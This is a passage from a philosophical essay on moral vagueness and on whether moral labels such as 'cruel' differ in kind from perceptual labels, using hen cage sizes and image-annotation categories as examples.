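The argument rules out two other explanations of moral vagueness and concludes that the moral facts themselves are indeterminate. A common explanation of why "tall" is vague is that people's usage doesn't single out one exact height, and that slightly different usage would favour different heights. Roughly, Schoenfield holds that a robust realist can't say this about "permissible", because what people may do should not depend on small differences in how they use a word. Epistemicists, who think "tall" has a sharp but unknowable cut-off, face a similar problem,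 since they usually say nobody can know the cut-off because it shifts with tiny changes in usage.

For the cages, this would mean that for some sizes there is no fact about whether keeping an ordinary hen in them is permissible. A legal minimum size could still be a sensible rule, but it would not mark a point that inspectors had discovered. One could also take the argument as a reason to doubt robust realism, because many philosophers find it hard to understand how the world itself could be vague.

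### Does the line run somewhere else?

Perhaps it is better to sort labels by what makes them correct than by whether they are moral or perceptual. A label might be correct because of a hidden fact, a rule that a community accepts, or the purpose for which someone needs it. Whether two photographs show the same person and whether hens feel pain both depend on hidden facts, although only the first is a task for image recognition. Whether a banknote is legal tender and whether a picture breaks a platform's written policy both depend on accepted rules. The label "laptop" has more in common with either of these rule-based cases than with the identity of a face.

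Many labels depend on several kinds of question at once. Whether an ordinary farmer is cruel depends on what the animals feel, what the farmer knows and intends, and how much such treatment matters. Separating these questions also helps annotators see where to look for an answer.

Sorting labels by their source of ground truth narrows the dispute about moral concepts but leaves open what makes the evaluative part correct. Realists will say that a fact does, and people who think morality rests on agreement will say that a community's acceptance does. Expressivists, who think that moral claims express attitudes, may say that nothing makes it correct in the way that ancestry makes the label "sidewinder" correct.

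Once people know everything about a portable computer and have agreed on a rule for naming it, they have nothing left to ask. But people could know all the facts about the hens, agree on the law and understand what the inspection is for, and still ask whether the cages are cruel. That supports the view that moral concepts differ from perceptual ones in kind, but the difference concerns one part of the judgement, and most disputes about pictures don't involve that part. The same kind of question can also arise with perceptual words. When a school decides what counts as a weapon or a council decides what counts as a vehicle, people can ask whether the decision was fair or safe, and those questions are as open as the one about the cages.
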